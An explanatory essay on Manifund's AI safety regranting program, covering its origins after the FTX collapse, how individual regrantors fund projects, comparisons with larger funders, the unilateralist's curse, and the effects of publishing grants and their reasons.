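# Manifund's theory of change: fast, decentralized and public grantmaking for AI safety

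## What Manifund is and how a regrant works

Manifund is a small American charity that passes money from donors to projects, chiefly in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In its signature program, regranting, a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone where the money goes, without a committee vote. Most regrantors are working AI safety experts who make grants on the side. Manifund posts every grant, called a regrant, on its website with the recipient's name, the amount and any reasons the regrantor wrote down. Its staff, chiefly the co-founder Austin Chen, believe that grants made this way reach good work sooner than money from larger funders.

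### From prediction markets to grantmaking

The charity grew out of Manifold, a company whose website lets people bet on questions about the future. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, who runs his own grants program, asked Manifold to build a market for a small round of forecasting grants. Chen brought in a programmer, Rachel Weinberg, and they built a working site in two weeks, according to Manifund's review of 2023. Investors used the site to trade impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. A registered charity, Manifold for Charity, backed the site and could accept tax-deductible gifts.

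Manifund added regranting a few months later because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankruptcy also ended the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm. The Future Fund had been a major source of money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, and for the AI safety groups that depended on it. Applicants to the remaining funders then waited especially long for answers. Manifund's staff had experienced such waits themselves.

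In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor it calls "D". D liked how the Future Fund had made grants and wanted to give $1.5 million through regrantors D chose. Manifund already had a website, charitable status and a way to pay people. By its own account, it was also in a lull while it waited for the certificate round to finish. It launched the program in July 2023 with 14 regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and about $2 million to spend over six months. D picked the five regrantors with the large budgets. Manifund picked the rest and funded them mostly from another funder's general grant.

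### The Future Fund as model

The Future Fund tried several ways of giving money away in 2022 and thought regranting was the most promising. Manifund kept the core of the design and listed its changes in the launch announcement. Anyone could donate to a regrantor's budget, whereas the Future Fund had spent only its own money. All grant information would be public, and nearly everything would run through the website. Manifund was also much smaller. By its figure, the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million in the six months of its program, some fifty times what Manifund had available. Chen added in the comments that Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, while the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. This was partly because Chen suspected that the earlier pay scheme had created bad incentives.

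The tie to FTX was also financial. A Future Fund regrantor's offer had started Manifold's first investment round, and the Future Fund had given about $500,000 toward the charity. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, reports that FTX sued Manifold over that money in 2024, seeking $508,000. FTX added the charity to the suit in July 2025 and now demands at least $1,508,000 from the defendants, according to the same report. The case was still open in September 2026. The amount demanded is about three quarters of what Manifund's regrantors gave away in their latest yearly cycle, so losing the case would hurt the charity financially.

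In the same month, Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. In the announcement, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Chen gave "a keen debt" to the Future Fund as part of the reason for hiring her. Carol is a pseudonym Ellison had used at work.

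### The larger funders

Much of the case for Manifund depends on comparing it with three bigger or older funders, so it helps to know how each decides what to fund.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest AI safety funder by a wide margin. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its professional staff find most grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications. Rough estimates put its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account, reports nearly $490 million for 2025, but that figure covers the broader category of long-term and existential risk.

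The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a part of EA Funds, gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, much the same people Manifund serves. According to a commenter on Manifund's launch post who had served on the LTFF, its managers score each application and fund those with a high enough average. The LTFF is now in a transitional period. It has about $3 million a year, by a rough estimate, and warns applicants that money may come late.

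The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in rounds where several evaluators rank the applicants. It gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses the same process for several funders and has decided its first round of grants.

How long this money will keep growing depends heavily on the AI industry. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave to two expected stock-market listings. One of the two companies, Anthropic, has since gone public. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, so a crash in AI company values would hurt several safety funders at once.

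### One regrant, from donor to bank account

A small regrant from 2023 shows the steps. D gave money to Manifold for Charity and chose Adam Gleave, who heads the research organization FAR.AI, as one of the five people to spend it, with a limit of about $400,000. Gleave had once mentored a researcher who was well placed to write introductory material on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some AI safety researchers apply to neural networks. He decided to give $10,500 and did not need anyone else to agree. He explained on the project's public page that interest in the theory had surged, that good introductions would save many people time, and that the researcher had already collected the papers for a master's thesis.

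After a regrantor chooses a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, but they do not score the project a second time. In its rules for the program, Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but promises to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". Money cannot go to political campaigns, and companies must pass a closer check. Regrantors can fund their own projects but face more scrutiny when they do. In its review of 2023, Manifund said it had turned down two recommendations that it would otherwise have approved, because regrantors rushed to spend their budgets in December and together offered more than the pool held.

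Once staff approve a regrant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the Manifund site, and the recipient withdraws it to a bank. Manifund gets the grant agreement signed and makes the transfer, which many donors could not easily do alone. Wealthy Americans often give through donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay out only to registered charities, but many regrants go to a single researcher or to a group a few weeks old. Manifund therefore acts as fiscal sponsor, receiving and paying out the money on behalf of a project without charitable status, as it explains in its pitch to donors. At the launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take under two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient.

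Through the open call, anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's site without knowing a regrantor. Regrantors and members of the public can then fund it, much as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In 2023 people submitted 150 projects this way, and about 40 individual donors gave them $95,000. Chen spent half of his regranting budget on proposals from the open call. Screening the proposals was steady work for Manifund's staff of two.

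Manifund asks donors to the regranting program to contribute 5% toward its running costs. That comes to $100,000 on $2 million, which will not pay for much of a team, so Manifund needs funders for itself as well as for its regrantors. In an earlier application to another funder, it sought $500,000 to support four or five full-time staff and some larger experiments.

### Scale, and the 2026 program

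In 2023 Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects, $2.01 million of it as grants and the remaining $45,000 through the certificates. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed a total of $5.1 million in 331 regrants to 201 projects as of mid-2026. Regrants outnumber projects because regrantors often fund projects that others have already chosen, or pay in installments. The 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, accounts for $2.0 million and 146 regrants. By subtraction, only a little over $1 million went out between the end of 2023 and spring 2025.

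In the 2025 cycle, regrants ranged from $50 to $200,000, and three quarters were for about $10,000 or less. Together they equaled roughly 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year. Regrants are only part of the money Manifund handles. Piancey, citing Manifund's data, puts the total across all its programs at almost $20 million, including grants that other donors and programs route through its accounts.

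For 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million and ideally $5 million. With $2 million, it would repeat the previous year's program, giving 10 to 15 regrantors starting budgets of $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a track record and $50,000 each to 20 others, leaving about $1 million. Manifund also invited people, especially AI company employees, to become regrantors with their own money if they had at least $50,000 to donate.

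Manifund then published a list of 34 people it would like to appoint, with $50,000 for each, which is less per person than in the first plan. It wrote that many of them had said yes and that it had yet to hear whether others were interested. The offer still depended on fundraising ("If we raise $2m"). In the posts that set out the 2026 program, Manifund did not say how much it had raised or name a final group of regrantors.

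### The theory behind it

Manifund set out its case early, in a summer 2023 application to Coefficient Giving for $5 million in unrestricted funding. According to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, it had raised about $2.4 million by then: $1.5 million from D, $0.5 million from the Future Fund and $0.4 million from the SFF. It had committed about a third of that. The request was about twice what Manifund had ever raised, and its purpose was delicate because Manifund was offering to help the field's largest funder hand decisions to people outside the funder's own staff.

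Manifund argued in the application that central grantmakers' time had become a bottleneck, and that people with small budgets could find projects through their work and friendships and commit to them easily. In *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*, Sempere (2023) rated the Manifold team as highly competent with technology, and rated EA Funds, the nearest comparison, as the opposite. He also disclosed that Manifund had given him a $50,000 budget. Manifund did not receive a grant of the size it had requested. In its review of 2023, it called fundraising for regrantors the main constraint on the program, and in 2026 its staff put the total regranting budget since launch at $5.2 million.

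In Manifund's theory of change, one person with a budget decides faster than a committee and knows of people and projects that a central office does not. The money therefore arrives early, when a project has few other backers and a few thousand dollars can determine whether it starts. The grant and the reasons for it are public, so later funders can use them to evaluate the project. The theory also predicts that the program's grant decisions will improve over time, because regrantors who chose well receive larger budgets as results come in.

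Most of this was in the application, but the argument for openness has changed since. In 2023 Manifund expected publication to build trust, show applicants what funders wanted and let new grantmakers establish a record. By its 2025 program, Manifund was also claiming that a regrantor's public comments help a project raise money elsewhere. That claim is stronger, and easier to check against what other funders did. Manifund has promised larger budgets to regrantors with good judgment throughout. Keeping that promise requires results that show within a year or two and new money to reward them, both of which are hard for a program of this size to get.

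## How individual budgets are meant to bring speed and varied judgement

Before a committee funds a project, several people have to find time to read about it, and enough of them have to like it. A regrantor who already knows the applicant can decide after one conversation.

People who decide alone can act on things they know but cannot easily prove to others. Suppose five fund managers score projects from 1 to 5 and fund anything that averages at least 3.5. One has worked with the applicant for a year and gives a 5. The other four have only a short proposal, and each gives a 3. The average is 3.4, so the project is not funded. With a separate budget, the manager who knew the applicant could have funded it alone. Manifund also expects regrantors to take more risks than a committee would, because each is personally responsible for the result.

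### Early examples

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez was mentoring junior researchers who had run short of computing power and credits for using AI models. He contacted Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five regrantors with large budgets, who recommended $200,000 within a few days and gave another $200,000 two months later. In a comment quoted in Manifund's review of that year, Aschenbrenner said he had relied heavily on Perez's enthusiasm for the projects. Chen had written at the launch that a vote made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. By that standard the $400,000 called for a vote, although Aschenbrenner saw the group's progress before he committed the second half.

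Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialized in biosecurity, worked on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Two people needed money to prepare a far-UVC proposal for the British government by an October deadline. Kleinwaks gave $41,700, most of a $50,000 budget. A funder that took three months would probably have missed the deadline. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, had told Kleinwaks about the project but had a conflict of interest and gave no money.

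Becker says his best grant was $7,200 to Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long wanted AI companies to give him a desk and access to their models, but was unsure whether to ask. He had not applied to any grant committee. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time, which he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded the research group Eleos AI. According to Manifund, Eleos has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

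Becker had expected more grants like this. He thought his unusually large professional network would be his advantage, but wrote afterwards that it had hardly mattered. Of his eight grants, one came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only the grant to Long relied on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He guessed that good leads come from talking to people in person, which he had done little of that year, and that a share of $50,000 is too small for the most ambitious ideas. His experience weakens the claim that regrantors mostly fund opportunities that only they know about.

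### How fast the money moves

At launch, Manifund estimated that grants would take under two weeks from the first conversation. For 2025 it promised under one week "when needed", but counted from the regrantor's recommendation, which leaves out the time spent deciding. Manifund has published no actual average for either period. One recipient praised its prompt payment and recalled another funder that had paid nine months late.

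Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists other funders' response times as of November 1, 2026. The LTFF, once the closest comparison, is no longer among them. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund, which serves much the same applicants. At launch, EA Funds declined to promise response times until it was sure it could meet them. The new fund now gives a response time but warns that replies are slower than usual.

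| Funder | Time from application to decision |
|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, grants up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | 12 days on average |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the LTFF) | 6 to 8 weeks, stated |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | within 3 months, stated |
| SFF, 2026 main round | just over 5 months, from deadline to announcement |

Manifund could miss its own targets by several weeks and still be much faster than Coefficient Giving or SFF's main round. But its speed is no longer unusual among funders of small projects. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, has made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all in 2026. In Manifund's *Find funding fast*, Chen recommends it to applicants who are in a hurry. SFF also has about 40 "speculators", who each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve quick grants on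 their own. Their budgets total about $20 million, roughly ten times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle.

### Choosing the regrantors

If nobody reviews a regrantor's choices, most of the program's quality depends on who gets a budget. In 2025 Manifund looked for people with good taste, preferably shown by a record of early support for people who later did well. It wanted regrantors who could spend five or more hours a month meeting applicants and writing up grants. It also valued deal flow, the supply of fundable projects that reaches someone through their work, and noted that managers tend to have more of it than researchers. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who could already get projects funded by other means.

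The 2026 criteria are looser. Manifund now asks for at least one of taste, deal flow and "hustle", and preferably more. It welcomes busy people if their jobs bring them good projects. It also invites grantmakers from Coefficient Giving and other large funders, reasoning that they come across projects too small or odd for their employers. Those grants could still support projects that would otherwise go unfunded. But as more regrantors come from large funders, their judgement adds less to what those funders already have.

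Manifund also tries to cover different places, research fields and kinds of organization. In 2023, a reader of the launch post objected that the regrantors seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America and few people from Asia. Manifund's staff agreed the group was too centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect on what I choose to fund". He thought varied knowledge and opinions mattered more. The 2026 wish list is mixed by that standard. It includes policy advocates, a protest organizer and an independent researcher on digital minds, but six of the 34 people work at Anthropic. Manifund listed one person under the heading for people with unusual networks, a college student on leave to work at an AI safety center, and admitted it wanted more.

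The sharpest complaint about selection concerned the $50,000 budget of Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's programmer. An anonymous commenter called it "kind of corrupt" to give that money to the founder's girlfriend, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that they were by then married, and that he had consulted Scott Alexander and the charity's advisers before hiring her. He said staff needed to make real grants to build a good tool for grantmakers, and that he had told the main donor in advance. Weinberg agreed that she would not qualify for a normal grantmaking job and said she had not wanted the budget at first. She listed improvements to the site that had come from using it.

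Other commenters suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Chen replied that this would pay for one or two months of someone's salary, or about one regrant. His answer explains why Weinberg needed a larger budget, but not why she was the best person to receive $50,000. Three years later, Manifund put her on its wish list, noting that she is married to Chen and citing her early grant to the research group Timaeus. A good grant is evidence of her judgement, but it doesn't show whether the original choice was fair.

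### Large and small budgets in 2023

Manifund's first year allows a rough comparison of large and small budgets. Five regrantors with up to $400,000 each ($1.4 million in total) initiated 5 grants and supported 15. Eleven regrantors with about $50,000 each ($400,000 in total) initiated 11 grants and supported 41. Manifund rated the large budgets 7 out of 10 and the small ones 8. It thought the people with large budgets were too busy, and that even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Evan Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants.

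Both groups, however, initiated exactly one grant per person. The large-budget group had $280,000 for each new project, and the small-budget group had about $36,000. That favors small budgets if the aim is to start many projects, but it is weak evidence about quality. The groups were also chosen differently. D had picked people with strong credentials, while Manifund deliberately included some people who had never made grants.

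Until the last weeks of December, much of the large regrantors' money seemed likely to go unspent. Then three of these regrantors, including Hubinger, sent in many recommendations at once. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared at the end of the year, and concluded that the regrantors could have made the same grants earlier or found slightly better ones. The rush led staff to turn down two recommendations, and Manifund later apologized to the people affected. Manifund now tells donors that regrantors can make offers knowing they have the money, but this was not true for those two projects. The rush also shows that payment times leave out part of the delay, since a transfer within a week does little for a project that has waited months for a regrantor to act.

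### Larger budgets for good grants

Manifund promises larger budgets to regrantors who choose well. It compares this to a prediction market, where good forecasters gain influence as they win and prices should become more accurate. So far, budgets have been only loosely tied to results. Manifund raised Hubinger's budget in 2023 because he was active, long before anyone could know how his grants would turn out. Becker is a better example of the promise, since he had about $50,000 in 2023 and his entries on Manifund's dashboard for the 2025 cycle total roughly $350,000. The entries for Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, total about $450,000. Together the two directed some 40% of that cycle's money, a large share for a program meant to draw on many people's judgement. In its wish list for 2026, Manifund offers former regrantors and newcomers the same $50,000.

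Becker himself doubted in 2023 that one regrantor's budget could grow very far. He argued that a regrantor's first grants look unusually good because they use up the best opportunities that person knows about. Chen replied that most people with $50,000 could spend $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, and that Manifund could always add more regrantors. Abramovitch thought he could give away more than $500,000 a year. He added that with more money, regrantors could fund whole projects instead of putting in $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping others would follow.

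Becker agreed that he could give out about $1 million while working part-time. But he felt that his returns had dropped sharply after the first $10,000, most of which went to Long. After that, he wrote, a bet on him became "a bet on my taste, not a bet on my private information". He also noted that over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to three established recipients that hardly needed regranting, though Abramovitch attributed the funding for one of them to a matching offer by other funders.

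Chen's suggestion to add people is stronger than his suggestion to enlarge budgets. Manifund now argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If so, that is also a reason to be careful about rewarding the best regrantors with much larger budgets, because the extra money would go to their later, weaker ideas.

In 2026, Manifund began to recruit self-funded regrantors, who bring in new money and new decision-makers. They do not fit the feedback loop, because the size of their budgets depends on their wealth, regardless of their record. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, tried a version of self-funded regranting and had made ten grants of $10,000 when Chen wrote about it. Manifund also lets such donors invest in companies or lend to them, and returns any proceeds to the donor's account on the site.

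### The arithmetic of solo decisions

Letting 13 people decide separately raises the chance that at least one will fund a good project, but also the chance that at least one will fund a bad one. Suppose each of 13 regrantors, the number Manifund had in 2025, has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a certain bad project. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. If each has a 30% chance of recognizing and funding a certain good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.7¹³, or 99%.

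The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues called the danger in the first result the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act without the others, the most optimistic member decides whether the thing happens, and that person may simply have made the largest mistake. Everyone involved can mean well. The same assumptions show what happens if a project needs more than one approval:

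| Approvals needed out of 13 | Bad project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 99% |
| Two | 14% | 94% |
| Seven (a majority) | about 1 in a million | 6% |

In numerical terms, Manifund's case against committees is that a majority vote almost never funds the bad project but rejects most of the good ones. Requiring a second approval removes most of the bad grants and few of the good ones, but in practice it would slow decisions, and the second person would often lack the private knowledge that made the first one confident.

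These figures hold only if regrantors decide independently, and Manifund's do not. Manifund reports that Weinberg and another regrantor added money to Timaeus because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. In the 2025 cycle, seven of the eight best-funded projects had money from two or more regrantors. If all 13 regrantors always agreed, the chances would fall back to 5% for the bad project and 30% for the good one.

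The calculation also assumes that all 13 regrantors look at every project. If only two hear of a good project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 51%. All 13 may see a weak proposal posted on Manifund's site, while perhaps only one knows a person like Long, who has not thought of applying. The real tradeoff is therefore less favorable than 99% against 49%.

The unilateralist's curse is serious when a project can hurt people outside the program, for example by spreading dangerous knowledge. It matters less when a project is merely useless, because a failed $10,000 grant costs the donor only $10,000, and hits-based giving accepts many such losses. Manifund guards against harmful grants through its staff's veto and any objections that its public write-ups attract.

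### Part-time experts and professionals

Manifund argues for using part-time grantmakers because anyone's view of the field is limited, and because appointing another expert is easier than hiring and managing another employee. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, made a stronger claim when he announced its closure. He wrote that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organizations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop the deep understanding needed to back a promising idea that others overlook. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and started Lightcone Commons, told Chen much the same.

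EA Funds has taken the opposite approach and given the Transformative AI Fund a full-time team. It argues that people who see thousands of applications know the field better than most individuals can, and it credits the recent growth of its animal welfare fund to a leader who went full-time. Parikh partly agreed, writing that dedicated staff help greatly with working through small applications. The LTFF's grant record supports this point. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, under managers who mostly had other jobs, and only 20 in 2025. Part-time experts may well judge a project better once they look at it, but a fund open to all applicants also needs someone whose job is to answer them.

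### Pooling rankings and letting the donor go last

SFF uses many people's judgement in a different way. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each evaluator states how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. A program then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving out some of each one's money at a time according to the values they stated. The donor rates the evaluators in a similar way and sees which grants would result before settling the amounts. Manifund's donors, by contrast, choose people before knowing what those people will fund.

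Grantmaking takes evaluators' time as well as applicants'. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an SFF evaluator in 2026, reported over 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and thought the process was breaking down. Becker estimated that his eight regrants would have taken about 59 hours, including time spent on projects he looked at and declined.

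Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to keep SFF's method but reduce the work. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and backers of the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $1 million wants a project to have up to $100,000, and a funder with $3 million wants it to have up to $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger funder pays the remaining $50,000. Applicants in the first round, which closed in August 2026, were to wait two months for recommendations. Habryka hopes to cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

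Pooling does not remove the unilateralist's curse, because no funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Critics can argue against the grant before the money is sent, but the funder does not have to listen.

Lightcone Commons has its own version of a regrantor, the "direct grantor", who can fund a project immediately and alone. If the next round awards that project money, the first dollars of the award refill the grantor's budget. A grantor whose choices other evaluators reject runs out of money unless a funder steps in. This gives feedback within months, much sooner than Manifund can get it by waiting for results. But it rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like, so a grantor who saw something that everyone else missed would do badly.

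## Publishing applications, grants and reasons

Regrantors can make grants without anyone else's agreement, but Manifund asks them to explain their decisions publicly. Manifund publishes each proposal along with the names, the amount and the regrantor's reason, and anyone can comment or vote on it. According to Manifund's standing rules for the program, this gives regrantors useful feedback and makes them accountable for their decisions. Visitors can sometimes see offers before the money is transferred. For example, the Manifund account page of *grantmaking.ai*, another grantmaking project, listed $239,650 in pending offers by project.

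Manifund expects publication to win other funders' attention and trust, give regrantors a record, and guide applicants. It also wants outsiders to point out mistakes.

### How the detail compares

In its case for the 2025 program, Manifund wrote that it gives more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. It didn't say how it measured this.

Manifund is unusual in publishing grant applications. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants, usually with a short note on the purpose of each, but doesn't publish the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes recipients and amounts. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also names nine of that year's twelve evaluators (the other three chose to stay anonymous), but doesn't give their reasons for each grant. One of the nine, Mowshowitz, has partly made up for this by publishing his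 own reviews of charities in 2024 and 2025, and planned another for 2026.

Lightcone Commons shares more than SFF does, but mainly with people who use the platform. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application by default. Funders can also read records of the evaluators' debates.

The LTFF used to be a serious rival on this point. When the Long Term Future Fund (2019) announced the grants from its first round that year, it published its reasoning with them. In 2023 one of its managers publicly reconsidered a $200,000 grant to Manifold. The fund has since closed, so Manifund's claim is easier to defend now than in 2019. The claim is probably true if "detail" includes the application and the comments, but it is less certain for the reasons alone, because these vary a lot.

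Manifund's dashboard lists 25 contributions from regrantors to the eight best-funded projects of the 2025 cycle. It shows at least the start of a reason for 19 of them, which make up about 94% of the money. The largest contribution without a reason there is $30,000. Some of the reasons are thin. Ethan Perez, by then a regrantor, explained $100,000 for the research group Forethought in two sentences. He praised its influence on his own work but did not say what the money would pay for. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of past grants for Manifund, Richardson also regretted how little the public could learn about a confidential $200,000 grant to the research group Epoch AI.

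### Attracting other funders

A public proposal saves other funders the work of finding the project, and a grant from a named expert gives them a reason to take it seriously. In the best-documented example, from 2024, the researcher Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic update of *Shallow review*, a survey of AI safety research he had co-written the year before, or up to $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, quickly gave $9,000 between them. Chen then mentioned the project in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy learned of it there, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund's site.

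That made a total of $26,000, $9,000 more than Leech's highest request. The fuller version was supposed to include a polished report for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to pay for that part and Leech did not produce it. The surplus went toward the next year's edition. Richardson noted that the 2024 survey received about half as many upvotes as its predecessor. He still endorsed the grant, but Nanda, who had helped pay for it, was less sure that it had been particularly good.

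Manifund has since told a simpler version, in which Nanda gave $8,000 and Coefficient Giving funded "the rest". By Richardson's figures, Open Philanthropy supplied less than a third of the money that followed the regrants. The case is still good evidence that publicity can bring in a large funder, because Manifund can name the person who noticed and the post he saw. But much of the effect came from the forum post, and Leech could have written one himself. Open Philanthropy also made its own decision about what to fund, so the case is better evidence that publicity gets a project noticed than that it earns a funder's trust.

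Neuronpedia is a bigger success, but the link to publication is weaker. In July 2023 its founder posted a proposal on Manifund for what was then an idea for a game, and Chen gave the project its first funding, $2,500 from his regranting budget. Neuronpedia later became a set of open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists the LTFF, SFF, Superalignment Fast Grants and AISTOF as later funders.

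The open call worked at the start, since Chen found the project through it. But Chen runs the site, so he was one of the people most likely to see a new proposal. Manifund does not report that any of the four later funders discovered Neuronpedia through its page or relied on Chen's reasons. By then, those funders could also judge a working product, which was very different from the one Chen had paid for.

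The only evidence that public backing makes other funders trust a project is testimony. The main account comes from Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who credits public backing with helping his group raise money later. In a smaller example, Kidd told Manifund that someone had offered to discuss funding the training program MATS after seeing its post.

### Donations from the public

The open call offers a broader test, because strangers could give without asking anyone at Manifund. Publication attracted new donors, and many of the roughly 40 people who gave $95,000 this way in 2023 had never dealt with Manifund before. They gave about $2,400 each on average, but a single $25,000 donation to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom equals more than a quarter of the total. Individual donations came to less than 5% of the money Manifund sent out that year, and regrantors supplied nearly all the funding.

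Attention did not always bring in much money. In the program's first week, a proposal to prevent tooth decay with modified bacteria reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology site, and seven new small donors gave through Manifund. In its review of 2023, Manifund reports that the company behind the proposal received $40,600 from eight donors and two regrantors, and elsewhere that $40,000 came through two regrantors' budgets. If both figures are right, the eight donors gave about $600 in total.

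A newer route may matter more. *Lightcone Commons* now draws applications from Manifund, so a project can reach several other funders without applying to each one.

### A record for each regrantor

Because regrantors state their reasons when they give, a donor can later compare those reasons with what happened. Manifund did some of this for its 2026 fundraising, when its staff asked an AI tool to rank all past regrants in hindsight and used six of the tool's picks in a list of the program's best. In his review, Richardson described three regrants, worth $550,000 together, as poor fits for the program and named the regrantor behind each. Manifund published objections from two of the three regrantors, including Dan Hendrycks, who complained that the project he had funded had been public for only a couple of weeks.

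Donors have made little use of these records. Manifund expected good grants to attract donations to the regrantors who made them, but wrote after the first year that this "doesn't seem to have happened much". People preferred to give to particular projects. Becker saw only one person donate to regrantors' budgets, and most of that money went to Becker's.

The records also cover regrantors' reasons for giving better than they cover projects' results. Manifund said in 2023 that regrantors and recipients had little contact after payment, and that its own staff offered no further support. It thought its feedback was only slightly better than other funders', and considered asking regrantors to check in every month. Exceptions include Bloom, who sent Marcus Abramovitch monthly updates, and Robert Long, who wrote a final report calling Becker's grant "absolutely clutch". A donor comparing regrantors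 also needs reports on disappointing projects, but the recipients of those grants have less reason to write them.

Becker wrote that he had treated his own donations as something of a hobby, without much concern for results, but as a regrantor he felt forced to question how he decided. He attributed some of this change to the larger sums, but most of it to social pressure. He felt responsible for whether projects happened, had to choose among projects that nobody had yet approved, and was afraid to "look dumb publicly" in front of his peers. Afterwards he planned to stop his regular donations and give larger amounts less often, with more thought.

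Only the fear of looking foolish depends on publication, since Becker would have felt the rest even with a private budget. This fear could also make a regrantor choose respectable projects over strange ones, which would work against Manifund's hope that people deciding alone will take more risks.

Public explanations also take time. A week after the launch, regrantors had committed only about $70,000, and Chen wrote in Manifund's first newsletter that he suspected write-ups were causing part of the delay. He also mentioned "funder chicken", in which each regrantor waits for someone else to pay first. Manifund arranged an online session one evening to help people finish their write-ups.

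### Lessons for applicants, corrections from outsiders

Applicants can read earlier proposals, see which ones attracted money and copy what worked. Founders can also see which kinds of work already have support. These benefits are plausible, but the only evidence for them is testimony, mostly from Manifund itself. One applicant, Brian Wang, called it "a breath of fresh air" to discuss his antiviral proposal with Becker in real time. But Wang was praising feedback on his own application, and Manifund has not checked whether reading such exchanges helped later applicants write better proposals. Later applicants also see more reasons for funding a proposal than for rejecting one, because regrantors usually write when they give money. Someone whose proposal gets none may never learn why.

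Outsiders criticize Manifund's judgement. In the first newsletter, Chen praised the "stellar track record" of Holly Elmore, who wanted money to organize support for a pause in advanced AI development. A reader replied that her published research seemed typical, and that starting a fundraising page was hardly a sign of success. Another said promotional descriptions made them less likely to donate, because they lacked the time to work out how much was hype. Elmore partly agreed with the criticism of her research and thought it important to question praise when money was at stake. Chen called the objection "a really weird nitpick" and saw no need to change his summary.

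The exchange gave donors a somewhat useful second opinion, even if it didn't change Chen's mind. But Manifund's reviews do not name any regrant that an outsider's comment stopped or changed, so the evidence that public comments correct grant decisions is weaker than testimony. Publication has done more to disclose conflicts of interest. Two of the four regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure in the 2025 cycle added notes about their ties to it.

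### Private details and sensitive projects

An early commenter thought some information, such as an applicant's medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Chen replied that in an ideal world "almost no information would be kept private", perhaps with an exception for dangerous knowledge such as how to build bombs. He believed openness had been very good for Manifold, and he was less worried because applicants could go to other funders. He put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at about 30%, but its policy is still to publish.

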